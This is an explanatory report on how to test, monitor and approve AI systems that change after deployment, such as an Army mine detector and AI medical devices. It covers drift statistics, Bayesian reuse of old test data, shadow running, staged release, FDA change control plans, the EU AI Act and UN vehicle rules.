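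A good guard makes this calculation unnecessary. One example is an unmanned aircraft, flown by AI, that is safe as long as it stays inside a defined airspace. A conventional navigation system checks its position, and a conventional guidance system takes over if it is about to leave. If the AI learned badly, it could waste fuel or fly a poor search pattern, but it could not take the aircraft over a town. Designers can sometimes change the task to make such a guard possible. For example, a driverless shuttle bus on its own fenced track needs much simpler protection than one that shares a road with pedestrians.

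### Failures that no simple rule can catch

A guard can enforce a rule only if it can detect when the rule is being broken. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that this is difficult for their approach. A rule that a car must not hit pedestrians is easy to state, but the guard needs to detect where the pedestrians are. If it gets this information from the same AI that the rest of the car uses, it will miss anyone the AI misses.

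In 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was walking a bicycle across a road in Arizona. The car's sensors first detected her 5.6 seconds before the collision. Its software then classified her at different times as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and never settled on a prediction of where she was going. A rule about safe distances would not have helped without a stable prediction.

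Guards that avoid AI tend to be crude. Simple automatic braking can stop a car from hitting the one in front, but the American Automobile Association found that current versions did nothing to prevent sideways collisions at intersections. A guard that brakes at every doubtful shape would make the car unusable. Defenders of simple guards reply that a guard doesn't need to distinguish every kind of accident, because only a few responses, such as braking or swerving, are possible in the last second before a crash. But the guard still has to detect that a crash is imminent.

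Bloomfield and Rushby therefore suggest several layers, as in a nuclear power station, where one system runs the plant, another keeps it within safe limits, and a simple, thoroughly verified system shuts it down if both fail. In a car, the middle layer could use AI of a different design from the main system, so that the crude emergency brake would rarely have to act. They warn against simply multiplying the layers' failure rates. Two systems that each fail once in 10,000 attempts would fail together once in 100 million only if their failures were independent, and some situations are difficult for both.

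The mine detector shows how much a guard can leave uncovered. A simple program could stop the vehicle from speeding, leaving its assigned route or moving while the radar is faulty. But it could not recognise a plastic mine that the detector had missed, because if engineers could write a simple program to do that, they would not need the trained model.

They could instead keep the tested version running beside the learning one and sound a warning if either detects a mine. Learning could then add warnings but never cancel one, so the pair would catch every mine that the tested version would have caught. But the pair would also raise more false alarms. When one route in a hundred had mines, a warning from the route-clearing machine described earlier was right 17 percent of the time. If a second version raised as many false alarms on different routes, that figure would fall to about 9 percent,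 and crews would have even more reason to ignore the warnings.

### Does faster learning change the answer?

The 2020 estimate of learning speed came from programs that learned a difficult game through an enormous amount of trial and error. Current language models can pick up a task from a few examples in their instructions, and an agent can change its behaviour through a handful of saved notes. The safety of the coding agent discussed earlier changed markedly after only three rounds of ordinary software repairs, which is hardly an argument for letting agents learn. Given how little experience these systems needed, it is no longer safe to assume that a system will encounter too little in the field to change much.

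The testing burden has become a stronger argument against letting a fielded system learn. Suppose a detector could learn to recognise a new mine from five examples. To be 95 percent confident that it now finds at least 95 percent of such mines, a tester would need to see it find 59 in a row (0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05), however quickly it had learned. The tester would also need separate trials for sand and clay, and would have to start again the next time the detector learned something unless there was good reason to think the old results still applied.

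Automated tests could reduce this burden. Porter and colleagues left simulation and test automation to a later volume, so their advice does not fully account for them. A computer on the vehicle could replay thousands of stored scans after each change and restore the previous version if the score fell. This would show whether the detector had forgotten how to detect metal mines, provided that it never trained on those scans. But it could not show whether the detector had learned to detect the new mine properly, because the only scans of that mine would be the five it had trained on.

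So the 2020 advice still looks right for the part of the detector that recognises mines, because of the testing burden alone. It looks too strict where a simple guard can prevent every serious harm and learning the wrong thing would only make the system less efficient, as with an unarmed survey drone that learns to save fuel inside a fixed block of airspace.

The advice also covers more systems than it may have seemed to in 2020. Porter and colleagues defined the systems they opposed as those that change how they make decisions, whether or not the model's parameters change. That definition, read literally, covers any agent whose saved notes affect its later decisions. A programme could handle many of these notes in batches by collecting them from all units, testing the agent with them and releasing the approved ones under a new version number.

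That would work for a lasting lesson, such as scanning culverts twice, but not for the naval agent that tracks ships around a task group, because its notes are useful only while current. The navy could make the agent label each note as a sighting or a guess and delete it after a fixed time. Testers would still have to try the agent with a realistically full memory, since even irrelevant notes can change an agent's choices.

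## How does continuous assessment work, step by step?

Suppose the Army follows the 2020 advice and retrains its mine detectors in batches. Testing then continues as long as the detectors are in service. Testers record what they examined, vehicles log what they encounter, and the detector goes back for re-testing if a warning sign agreed beforehand appears. A retrained version has to pass old tests and new ones, run silently beside the version in use, and work on a few vehicles before the others get it.

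*Army researchers modernize breaching for ground platforms through AI-enabled explosive hazard detection* (Lafontaine, 2026) describes a prototype of this kind of equipment, which US Army staff demonstrated in April 2026. Its sensors and AI software fit on a variety of ground vehicles and robots.

The stages do not have to follow a strict order. The Acquisition Innovation Research Center's *Digital Transformation in Test and Evaluation* (2023), which a partnership of universities wrote for the Pentagon's independent test office, follows a learning system from training to use in the field and back to training. A programme may return to a late stage, such as tests of the whole system, without first repeating extensive tests of the model alone.

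### Recording the version and the patrols

Suppose version 7 of the detector has just passed its tests. The testers store an exact copy of everything that affects its behaviour, including the radar software, the settings and any saved memory, along with the test conditions and results. Later testers can use this copy to check what the evidence refers to, and the Army can return to it if an update goes wrong.

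In the field, the detector has to keep its own records. Porter and colleagues recommend built-in infrastructure for recording data, in which the system logs its decisions and the conditions in which it made them, and a secure pipeline sends the logs to those who need them. Testers can then learn from exercises and real missions they could not attend. The mine detector would store each radar scan, its score for the scan, whether it gave a warning, and what the crew found if they dug. It would also log soil moisture because, according to Army Recognition's *British Army tests AI drone for landmine detection*, wet soil changes how radar behaves.

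A system can use such records during the mission. *Terrain characterisation for online adaptability of automated sonar processing* (2024) describes an underwater vehicle that hunts mines with sonar. Its software classifies the seabed by type and estimates how well the mine recogniser works on each. In a simulated mission, the vehicle automatically went back over areas where expected performance fell below a limit set by the operator. A mine detector on a road could mark stretches of wet clay for a second pass in the same way.

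### Detecting drift

The engineers want to know whether version 7 still performs as it did in the tests, but nobody has a map of the real mines. They can at least count warnings. A simple drift statistic compares this week's count with the count that past experience would predict:

z = (*x* − *np*₀) / √(*np*₀(1 − *p*₀))

Here *n* is the number of routes driven in the week, *x* is the number that produced a warning, and *p*₀ is the share that did so in a reference period. The result is the gap between the actual and expected counts, in standard deviations.

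Suppose one route in a hundred has mines, and the detector has the error rates of the route-clearing machine described earlier, which recognised 99 percent of mined routes and passed 95 percent of clear ones. It will give a warning on 5.94 percent of routes. A fleet that drives 1,000 routes a week will get about 59 warnings a week on average, with a standard deviation of 7.5. If the false-alarm rate rises from 5 to 7 percent when the rains begin, the expected count rises to 79, and z averages about 2.7.

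The engineers have to choose how large z must be before they investigate. If they investigate whenever z is above 2 or below -2, they have about a 70 percent chance of catching this drift in any given week, and catch it after about a week and a half on average. But chance variation alone will cause two or three false alarms a year. With a limit of 3, false alarms fall to about one every seven years, but the average time to catch the drift rises to about two and a half weeks. A programme that can re-test cheaply should choose the lower limit. One that must close a test range for a month each time may prefer the higher limit, even though crews would be left with a worse detector for longer.

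Neither limit protects against the more dangerous kind of drift. If the enemy starts using plastic mines, the detector might recognise only 60 percent of mined routes. Only ten of the week's 1,000 routes have mines, so the number of warnings would fall by about four and z would average −0.5, which nobody would notice. Adding the weeks together would help, but the combined z would take about 15 weeks to reach an average of −2, and by then the detector would have passed about 60 mined routes as clear.

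Counting warnings is therefore a good way to catch extra false alarms but not misses. To catch misses, crews have to drive regularly over dummy mines at known positions. A detector that found only 60 percent of its targets would miss about eight out of 20 dummies, which is hard to overlook. The dummies must resemble the mines the enemy is actually laying, because the detector would go on finding metal dummies even if it missed the enemy's mines.

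A change in z can also have a cause other than the detector, such as a road that really does have more mines. So a drift alarm gives the engineers a reason to investigate but doesn't establish that the detector has got worse.

Richard and colleagues suggest monitoring what AI agents do. Testers first run the same task many times from the same starting point to learn how much the agent varies when nothing has changed. In service, a monitor compares the agent's recent tool use with that baseline. One framework they cite does this with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. Some monitors keep updating the baseline, which can reduce false alarms but may also make a slow decline look normal. Richard and colleagues would therefore pair such monitors with a fixed reference. For instance, the programme could keep an unchanged copy of the certified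 agent, periodically run it on a sample of live mission inputs, and check how far the agent in the field has drifted from it.

### From the trigger to a candidate

A re-test trigger sets out when these signals require a re-test. The Army could require one if z goes beyond 3, if a crew misses more than two dummies in a month, if anyone finds a kind of mine that was absent from the tests, or if the supplier changes any software. It helps to write these conditions down before fielding, because a programme office in the middle of a deployment will have many reasons to explain away an awkward result. The exact numbers are a matter of judgement. Richard and colleagues say nobody has established how much an agent's behaviour must change before someone should re-test it, return it to an earlier version or withdraw it, and they regard this as one of the main unresolved issues for agents.

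Say a crew digs up a plastic mine on a route that version 7 had declared clear. This triggers a reassessment. Until the system is fixed, commanders might have engineers sweep suspect routes by hand. Meanwhile, the developers collect recordings of the new mine, mix them with old recordings to limit forgetting, and train a candidate, version 8.

The candidate goes through two kinds of test before any patrol uses it. Regression tests repeat the earlier trials with metal and plastic mines in every soil. Testers then run the candidate on a withheld test set of recordings that the developers have never seen. Porter and colleagues propose setting the amount of regression testing according to the risk involved. In 2020 they saw no clear way to do regression testing robustly, cheaply and quickly, and doubted that a programme could manage even two of the three.

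### What it costs to start again

The arithmetic explains the pessimism. Let a trial be one drive over a buried dummy mine, and a failure be a miss. If the true miss rate is *p*, the chance of *n* trials in a row without a miss is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Testers can rule out, with 95 percent confidence, any miss rate that would make such a clean run less than 5 percent likely. That leaves an upper bound of

*p* ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

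So 300 trials without a miss support a claim that the detector misses no more than about 1 percent of mines. If the Army releases an update every week and gives each one the same test, it needs 52 × 300 = 15,600 trials a year. At ten minutes a trial, that is 2,600 hours on the test lane for only one kind of mine in one kind of soil. Two kinds of mine in three soils would take 93,600 trials.

Requiring zero misses is also a strict standard. A detector that misses 0.5 percent of mines, half the allowed rate, would get through 300 trials without a miss only 22 percent of the time. Testers could allow one miss, but they would then need about 470 trials to support the same claim.

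All of this assumes that the trials are independent. A detector that finds a dummy mine once will probably find it again, so thirty drives over each of ten dummies are not 300 independent trials. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, examine this problem using a nuclear power plant's safety system as an example. They conclude that assuming independence can make reliability claims extremely optimistic, and derive bounds that account for the assessor's doubts about independence.

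The simplest way to reduce testing is to update less often. Monthly releases would need 3,600 trials a year instead of 15,600, but the response to the enemy's new mine would take longer.

### Counting old evidence at a discount

Version 8 probably has a lot in common with version 7, so it seems wasteful to throw away 300 clean trials of version 7. Bayesian statistics offers a way to keep part of their value. The analyst starts with a probability distribution over the possible miss rates, called the prior, and uses the test results to update it. The updated distribution is the posterior. Old results can go into the prior at a reduced weight *a*, between 0 and 1:

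posterior ∝ initial prior × likelihood of new data × (likelihood of old data)^*a*

Statisticians call this a power prior. For tests that end in either success or failure, the formula has a simple meaning, which *Power Priors Based on Multiple Historical Studies for Binary Outcomes* (2017) sets out. Each old trial counts as a fraction *a* of a new one:

effective trials = *a* × old + new

Suppose version 8 completes 60 new trials without a miss. If *a* is 0.5, the testers have the equivalent of 0.5 × 300 + 60 = 210 trials, and the upper bound on the miss rate is 3/210, or about 1.4 percent. If *a* is 0, they have only the 60 new trials, and the bound is 5 percent.

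The discount applies again at every update, because trials of version 7 are weaker evidence about version 9 than about version 8. With *a* at 0.5 and 60 new trials a week, the effective total falls from 210 to 165, then to about 143, and eventually settles at 120, which supports a bound of only 2.5 percent. To hold the bound at 1 percent indefinitely, the testers need 300 × (1 − *a*) new trials for each update.

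| Weight on old trials (*a*) | Effective trials after the first update | Upper bound on the miss rate | New trials per update to hold 1 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 5% | 300 |
| 0.2 | 120 | 2.5% | 240 |
| 0.5 | 210 | 1.4% | 150 |
| 0.8 | 300 | 1% | 60 |
| 1 | 360 | 0.8% | 0 |

The last row shows why the choice of *a* matters. Giving old trials full weight assumes that a programme's updates never change the miss rate, and on that assumption the programme would never need to test again.

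The weight is a judgement about how similar the two versions are, and it can be too high or too low. Suppose the retraining did more damage than anyone thought, and version 8 misses 3 percent of mines. It still has a 16 percent chance of getting through 60 trials without a miss. If it did, testers who had set *a* at 0.5 would report that it misses at most 1.4 percent, which is false. If they had ignored the old trials, they would have reported at most 5 percent, which is true. But if the versions are almost identical, ignoring the old trials means that testers need 150 extra drives to reach the same 1.4 percent bound. Old data can also hide a real improvement, because misses by version 7 would still count against version 8 after the engineers had fixed their cause.

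According to *A Study on the Power Parameter in Power Prior Bayesian Analysis* (2022), analysts usually set the weight *a* by expert opinion or by checking whether old and new data conflict. Checking for conflict is of little use for a detector with a clean record, because zero misses in 300 trials and zero in 60 look consistent even if the second run was luck. Analysts can also treat *a* as unknown and estimate it along with the model's other parameters, but the answer depends on how they do it. When *Normalized Power Prior Bayesian Analysis* (2022) applied two versions of this method to the same data from a test for premature birth, one borrowed very little from the older study and the other borrowed a moderate amount.

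*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes how a sceptical assessor can work out the greatest doubt that remains reasonable after seeing the evidence, without settling on a single prior.

The Pentagon's independent test office accepts Bayesian methods, with conditions. Its guidance, DOT&E's *Bayesian Methods*, asks programmes to weight old data by relevance, to state in the test plan how they will use them, and to check how far the conclusion depends on the prior. It also forbids priors so strong that the operational test could barely change the conclusion. For example, if a programme gave full weight to 10,000 simulated trials with no misses, and the detector then missed six real dummies out of 60, the pooled miss rate would be 0.06 percent, compared with 10 percent in the live trials alone.

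### What researchers did with the Stryker data

The Acquisition Innovation Research Center tried such methods on the Stryker, a family of armoured vehicles. The Army required each type to average at least 1,000 miles between failures serious enough to end a mission. The usual analysis uses only data from the operational test, and *Improving Reliability Estimates with Bayesian Hierarchical Models*, by Fronczyk, Dickinson and Freeman, shows that this can produce very misleading estimates. For the commander's vehicle, the analysis gave an average of 8,494 miles between failures, based on a single failure among six vehicles, none of which had driven more than 2,000 miles. The estimate from developmental testing was under 2,200 miles, and nobody had made major changes to the vehicle between the two tests.

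The analysts then fitted one model to both phases. They gave each vehicle type its own failure rate and assumed that all types became less reliable by the same factor under operational conditions. The estimate for the commander's vehicle became more realistic, and the uncertainty ranges narrowed for the types with few failures. Using data from the seven other types, they also obtained an estimate for the medical evacuation vehicle, which had not failed in the operational test.

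The Center took this further. The Acquisition Innovation Research Center's *Test and Evaluation Methods for Middle-Tier Acquisition (MTA)* (2023) reports a comparison of three approaches:

- One model for all the data, as above. It is easy to build in assumptions, but analysts must refit the whole model whenever new data arrive.
- A chain of priors, in which each phase starts from the results of the last and the analyst reduces their weight where the system or its surroundings have changed.
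- A power prior whose weight comes from the data. It needs fewer assumptions and much more computing.

The chain is closest to what a regularly updated detector would need, since it accumulates evidence from one version to the next. After each batch of results, the team also checked whether a vehicle had already clearly met or clearly failed its requirement, in which case testing could have stopped. They then calculated how many test miles the Army could have saved on each vehicle type.

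In *A Comparison of Bayesian Methods for Integrated Test and Evaluation*, Krometis, Provost and colleagues (2025) measured how much each assumption affected the Stryker estimates. They found the methods promising but stressed that defensible results depend on careful, justifiable assumptions.

Another example from Fronczyk and colleagues, an invented family of four combat vehicles, shows why. The vehicles went through three test phases, with repairs in between. The usual analysis showed that reliability had grown in two of the four, while the Bayesian analysis showed growth in all of them. But the Bayesian model assumed that repairs always help, so it could not have shown anything else. That assumption may be reasonable for brakes and fuel pumps, but it would be dangerous for a retrained model, which can get worse.

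So far this work has shown that pooling is useful for hardware that changed little between tests, but not how to choose *a* for a model whose parameters have all changed. It had also not yet been used in real programmes when the Acquisition Innovation Research Center's *Digital Transformation in Test and Evaluation for AI/ML, Autonomous, and Evolving Systems* (2024) reported that the team had improved a software tool for these analyses and planned a pilot. A more basic obstacle is that analysts typically can't combine data from different test phases at all, partly because the results are scattered across unconnected spreadsheets, according to Freeman's presentation to a research review, *Digital Engineering for Test and Evaluation* (2024).

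### Twenty chances to slip through

Frequent updates also give bad versions more chances to pass. A detector that misses 1 percent of mines will get through 300 trials without a miss about 5 percent of the time. Testers may accept that risk for a single purchase. But suppose that, over a few years, the developers submit 20 updates that are each this bad. The chance that at least one of them passes is

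1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64 percent

To bring the chance down to 5 percent over all 20 updates, each update would have to pass nearly 600 trials without a failure, instead of 300. A bad version that gets through also does further harm if it becomes the standard for judging the next one. The testers should therefore compare each candidate with both its immediate predecessor and version 7, which has the strongest evidence.

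Replaying the same withheld recordings for every update saves money and takes a computer only minutes, but the recordings become a less reliable test with each reuse, even if the developers never see them. Suppose the developers submit 20 candidates that each find exactly 95 percent of mines overall, and the testers score them all on the same 300 recordings. Some will score higher than others by luck, and the best will score about 97 percent on average. If the programme picks that one, it will appear to have made progress when nothing has improved. If the developers also learn the scores, they can keep whatever changes happened to raise them, and over many rounds the detector will fit the quirks of those 300 recordings.

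Testers can slow this wear by reporting only whether a candidate passed, limiting the number of attempts, and holding back a second test set for the final decision before a major release. Eventually they need new recordings, which patrols can supply if someone other than the developer keeps a share of them out of the training data. Those recordings must also be labelled with what was actually in the ground.

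### Running in shadow and releasing in stages

Once version 8 has passed, it can go on patrol for shadow running, in which both versions receive the same radar scans but only version 7 can warn the crew. The vehicle logs what version 8 would have done.

This comparison lets engineers learn a good deal without knowing where all the mines are. They learn little where the versions agree, so they can send people to dig only where the versions disagree. *Test & Evaluation Best Practices for Machine Learning-Enabled Systems* (Chandrasekaran, Cody and colleagues, 2023) calls this differential testing and notes that it cannot reveal a fault that all the versions share. For example, if neither version recognises a new wooden mine, both will report the road as clear.

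They also describe metamorphic testing, which checks relationships that should hold whatever the right answer is. For example, a stretch of road contains the same mines whichever way the vehicle drives along it. If version 8 gives a warning in one direction but not the other, at least one of its results is wrong, and testers can tell this without digging. Two matching results could still both be wrong.

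The next step is a staged release. The Army might install version 8 on ten vehicles, then 50, then the whole fleet, pausing at each stage to study the logs. The main benefit is that fewer crews are exposed if something goes wrong. The first stage proves little by itself, because if ten vehicles drive 100 routes between them without trouble, the 3/*n* rule excludes only faults that affect more than 3 percent of routes.

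Reversion means going back to version 7 if version 8 performs poorly. The Army should decide in advance what would make it revert, and should keep the old version on every vehicle so that crews need not wait for a download that jamming may block. But version 7 missed the plastic mine, so reverting brings back that weakness along with the old strengths, and crews need to know which version they have. Reverting is harder for an agent with a memory. Richard and colleagues note that restoring an earlier snapshot discards whatever the agent has recorded since, including information it may still need.

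If the release goes well, the testers set an expiry date for its evidence. For example, the results might be valid for six months, on gravel and sand and for the listed kinds of mine, unless a re-test trigger fires sooner. Richard and colleagues want such conditions to have an owner who is responsible for acting when they run out. Version 8 then becomes the recorded version, and the cycle begins again.

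### Graded autonomy

Shadow running can also help decide whether to trust a system with a more dangerous job. Porter and colleagues propose this for systems that are too dangerous to test live and too hard to simulate convincingly. They compare it to training hospital doctors, who learn all the skills but at first perform only the less risky ones, under supervision, and answer questions about what they would do in harder cases.

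In one example, the Pentagon first certifies an autonomous fighter aircraft that can do several jobs for reconnaissance only. On these missions, the aircraft also records what it would have done if allowed to attack enemy equipment electronically. If evaluators find these shadow decisions good enough, the aircraft may begin to make electronic attacks, but a human must approve each one. More evidence could later justify less supervision. Unlike fielding a simple product and adding features later, this approach requires the riskier ability to be finished from the start.

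The mine detector could follow the same path. At first it gives extra warnings while engineers still sweep every route by hand. Its riskier job would be to declare a route safe without a sweep. It can record these decisions in shadow mode, where no one acts on them, and the engineers' sweeps then show whether they were right. This arrangement is unusually good because the sweeps provide the correct answers that field data normally lack.

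Gathering this evidence is slow, though. To support a claim that the detector mistakenly clears no more than 1 percent of mined routes, the Army needs about 300 mined routes without an error. If one route in a hundred is mined, that means sweeping 30,000 routes, which would take a fleet that covers 1,000 a week 30 weeks. If the developers release a new version every week, the evidence will be spread over 30 versions, and its value will again depend on *a*. A programme may therefore have to stop updating part of a system for a while before giving that part more responsibility.

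### What the field does not reveal

Once the hand sweeps stop, testers again rarely learn whether a route had mines. If a patrol crosses a cleared route safely, the route may have had no mines, or the vehicles may have driven past one. Simulations can hide this difficulty. SERC (2024), a university research centre that works for the Pentagon, describes a simulated mission to clear a path through a minefield with drones, ground vehicles and AI detection models of varying accuracy. A human expert can check the images, which is slower but more accurate in some cases. The ground vehicle that follows is assumed to find and clear every mine. No real unit has such a vehicle, so real logs will contain wrong verdicts that nobody corrects. Testers could estimate how many by occasionally sweeping randomly chosen cleared routes by hand.

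Rare disasters produce too few records for any of these statistics to be useful. Suppose a fault makes the detector declare a heavily mined road safe once in every 100,000 routes. The fleet would drive for almost two years, on average, before this happened once, and the detector might go through dozens of versions in that time. Testers have to look for such faults by constructing the worst conditions they can think of, or rely on safeguards outside the model.

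Shadow decisions are also limited because nothing in the world responds to them. The fighter may record that it would have jammed a radar, but the radar's crew would then have changed frequency or moved, and the log shows only what they did without jamming. The evaluators can judge the fighter's first move but must guess what would have followed. Version 8 of the mine detector has the same problem on a smaller scale. If it would have sent the patrol around a suspicious bend, the log has no scans of the detour, so the evaluators don't know what was buried there.

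## How do civil regulators approve a product that will change?

Continuous assessment produces a series of new versions, and somebody has to approve each one. If the review takes longer than the retraining, tested improvements sit unused. Medical regulators have the most developed answer. In the United States, a company applying to sell an AI device can describe the changes it expects to make later and how it will test them. If the regulator agrees, the company can make those changes without applying again.

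### Permission in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including diagnostic software. Most AI devices reach the market through 510(k) clearance, in which the manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale (the predicate). Novel devices of low or moderate risk go through the De Novo route, and the riskiest need premarket approval. If a manufacturer later wants to make a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, it usually has to submit the device again, which can take months. Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*, found that for AI devices authorised in 2024, the median time to authorisation was 151 days through 510(k) and 372 days through De Novo.

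Congress created an alternative in December 2022. *Title 21—Food and Drugs § 360e–4* of the U.S. Code lets the FDA approve a "predetermined change control plan" along with the device, and changes that follow the plan need no new submission. The device must be safe and effective without any of the planned changes, so a company can't get an inadequate product approved by promising to improve it. A company that uses such a device as a predicate must compare its new device with the version the FDA authorised, not with one the manufacturer has since changed under the plan.

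In *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), the FDA said a plan should contain a description of the changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their impact. The FDA (2025) kept all three in the current edition, issued that August.

The description lists a small number of specific changes and the reason for each. It also covers how often the device will change, whether people or software will make the changes, and whether every device will change in the same way. A ventilator program, for instance, might adapt differently at each hospital to suit its patients. Typical changes include retraining for better accuracy, accepting images from new scanners, and improving results for patients underrepresented in the original data. All changes must stay within the device's intended use.

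In the 2024 edition, the protocol covers four subjects:

- how the company will collect data and keep the test data away from the developers
- how it will retrain the model, and what will trigger retraining, such as drift or a certain amount of new data
- how it will test the result, and what counts as passing
- how it will release the update, inform users and monitor the device afterwards

The company has to compare each new version with both the original device and the version before it. It must also run regression tests on abilities that the change was not meant to affect.

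The impact assessment describes the benefits and risks of each change, how the changes affect one another, and their combined effect. For example, a company might retrain a heart monitor to raise fewer false alarms and also let it work with a cheaper sensor. Each change might be harmless alone, but together they could make the monitor miss weak signals.

If a new version fails its test, the company must record the failure and must not release the change. It may repeat the test only if an investigation traces the failure to something unrelated to the plan, such as a broken cable in the test equipment. This exception is reasonable, but it could let a bad version pass by luck on the second try.

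The manufacturer runs the test, judges the outcome and keeps the records, and the FDA does not see the results before each release. This weakens the old separation between developer and examiner. But the FDA has approved the pass mark beforehand. If a company departs from its plan, its device is generally "adulterated and misbranded" in law, and the company risks seizure of its products or an injunction.

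The FDA's hypothetical examples show where a plan's coverage ends:

| Device | Change within the plan | Change that needs a new submission |
|---|---|---|
| Intensive-care monitor that detects when a patient becomes unstable | Retraining to reduce false alarms, with sensitivity within a set margin of the original | Predicting instability before it begins |
| Skin-lesion analyser for doctors | Running on more phones, if their cameras meet a minimum standard | Using a heat-sensing camera, or offering the software directly to patients |
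| Program that recommends ventilator settings | Retraining for patients with a particular condition | The same retraining, checked against a different reference standard from the one in the plan |
| X-ray software that looks for misplaced feeding tubes | Detecting more of them, and working with more X-ray machines | Looking for collapsed lungs as well |

The ventilator example shows that the FDA approves the method for testing a change along with the change itself. A company that makes exactly the change it promised but tests it another way will probably have to apply again. It will usually also have to apply again to alter the plan.

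The FDA is also willing to consider plans for devices that update themselves in use, which aviation regulators still treat as a research topic. It suggests that manufacturers limit how far such updates can go. In all six of its examples, however, the manufacturer makes the change.

Other countries may follow. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum set out similar principles in *Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026), though some national regulators may not yet accept such plans.

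### The second version of a lung-scan reader

IMVARIA's Fibresolve analyses chest CT scans to help doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs that sometimes takes a surgical biopsy to confirm. The FDA authorised it in 2024, together with a plan for changes. Version 1 uses only the scan. Version 2 combines version 1's result with that of a second model, which also considers the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. If the extra information is missing, the device uses version 1.

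Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues (2026), in *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, describe the tests that version 2 had to pass. Some of the team work for IMVARIA. Version 2 had to meet the same fixed standards as version 1, with sensitivity significantly above 30 percent and specificity significantly above 80 percent. It also had to be "non-inferior" to version 1, which means that any loss had to be smaller than a margin fixed in advance:

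lower confidence limit of (version 2 − version 1) > −10 percentage points

This applied to sensitivity and specificity separately. Both versions read scans from the same 300 patients, of whom 83 had the disease. Version 1 recognised 34 of the 83, and version 2 recognised 37. Among the other 217 patients, version 1 was right about 188 and version 2 about 191. The gain in sensitivity was 3.6 points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −1.2 to +9.1. That rules out a ten-point loss, so version 2 passed. But the interval includes zero, so the test doesn't show that version 2 is better.

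Ten points is a generous margin for a device with a sensitivity of 41 percent. If each version only had to come within ten points of the one before, sensitivity could fall by several points at every update. The fixed standard prevents this. With 83 patients and a one-sided test at the 5 percent level, a version needs at least 33 correct detections to pass, only one fewer than version 1 achieved. If it failed, hospitals would keep the version they had.

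The test is much weaker as evidence about present-day patients, because its 300 cases come from registries and clinical trials that collected them between 2005 and 2018. Comparing two versions on these scans is a good way to check whether retraining has done damage, but it can't show whether both versions now perform worse on the scanners and patients of 2026. Finding that out requires monitoring the device in use.

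### Few plans, and little visible monitoring

According to Almarie and colleagues, 28 of the 168 AI devices that the FDA authorised in 2024 (16.7 percent) had a change control plan. The FDA published its final guidance on these plans only in December of that year, so this figure mostly reflects early adopters. Outsiders would find it hard to notice if a later version got worse, because the public summaries gave both sensitivity and specificity for only 49 of the 168 devices.

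Evidence of monitoring after sale is even scarcer. *A scoping review of reporting gaps in FDA-approved AI medical devices* (Muralidharan et al., 2024) examined documents for 692 devices authorised between 1995 and 2023. Only 9 percent included a prospective study for surveillance after sale. These counts measure what companies disclosed, and some may monitor their devices without reporting it publicly.

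The FDA's more general guidance on managing AI devices throughout their lives would help to fill this gap. *From Bench to Bedside* notes that the January 2025 draft discusses monitoring plans to detect drift. The guidance was still a draft in October 2026, when the FDA made finishing it a priority for the coming year (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*). The agency also planned to draft guidance on generative AI. In an August discussion paper, it had asked for views on how to evaluate such devices and monitor them after sale (FDA, 2026).

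### Learning systems under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act (2024) extends advance permission beyond medicine to other "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness. Before selling one, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, which checks the system against the Act's requirements, including those for accuracy, data quality and human oversight.

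Under the EU AI Act, a "substantial modification" requires a new assessment. Article 3 defines a change as substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the first assessment and it affects compliance with the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, or if it alters the system's intended purpose. Under Article 43, changes to a system that continues to learn after sale, and to its performance, are not substantial if the provider fixed them in advance and described them in the technical documentation.

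A bank's credit-scoring model that retrains every month on new repayment records could keep its original assessment if the provider had documented in advance both the retraining and the resulting performance. Documenting the performance is harder, because the provider has to predict how well a model will work before anyone has trained it. In practice, the provider would probably set performance limits and block any update that falls outside them.

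European providers face less outside scrutiny than the FDA's applicants. For most of the high-risk uses the Act lists, the provider does its own conformity assessment, so no independent examiner has to agree that the planned changes are sensible.

Article 15 requires developers of systems that go on learning to reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs, and to counteract any such feedback loops that remain. In one such loop, a bank gets repayment data only for the loans its model approved. The bank could counteract this by approving a small random sample of the applicants its model would have rejected and seeing how many repay. Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's life. Under Article 73 they must also report serious incidents to the authorities, usually within 15 days of learning of them.

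None of these high-risk duties applies yet, so there is no record of how well the exemption for planned changes works. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The Act excludes systems exclusively for military use, though a European army could adopt its rules voluntarily.

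### Watching automated cars in service

United Nations vehicle rules rely more on supervising the manufacturer. UN Regulation No. 157 covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways without the driver steering. To get approval, a manufacturer must show that it has a process for monitoring safety-related incidents in service and correcting the weaknesses they reveal. It must also report critical incidents, such as collisions, to the approval authority.

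A separate rule, UN Regulation No. 156, covers software updates. The manufacturer needs a certified system for managing them, and must renew the certificate at least every three years. Before each update, the manufacturer checks whether the new software affects anything that the authority approved. If so, it may have to apply to extend the approval, even if it had planned the change for years. An update that doesn't affect the approved features can go ahead.

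Monitoring suits cars because the manufacturer will usually find out if one of its cars crashes, though it may not hear about every near miss.

### A change plan for the mine detector

Suppose the US Army wrote an FDA-style plan for its mine detector. The plan could list three changes: retraining for wetter soils, a replacement antenna and a lower false-alarm rate. Its protocol would set a minimum detection rate for each kind of mine in each soil, and a version that met those rates could go to the field without another full operational trial. This could work because engineers can foresee these changes and test each one on buried dummy mines. It would work even better for a program that predicts engine failures in Army trucks, because trucks wear out in fairly familiar ways and mechanics soon find out whether a prediction was right.

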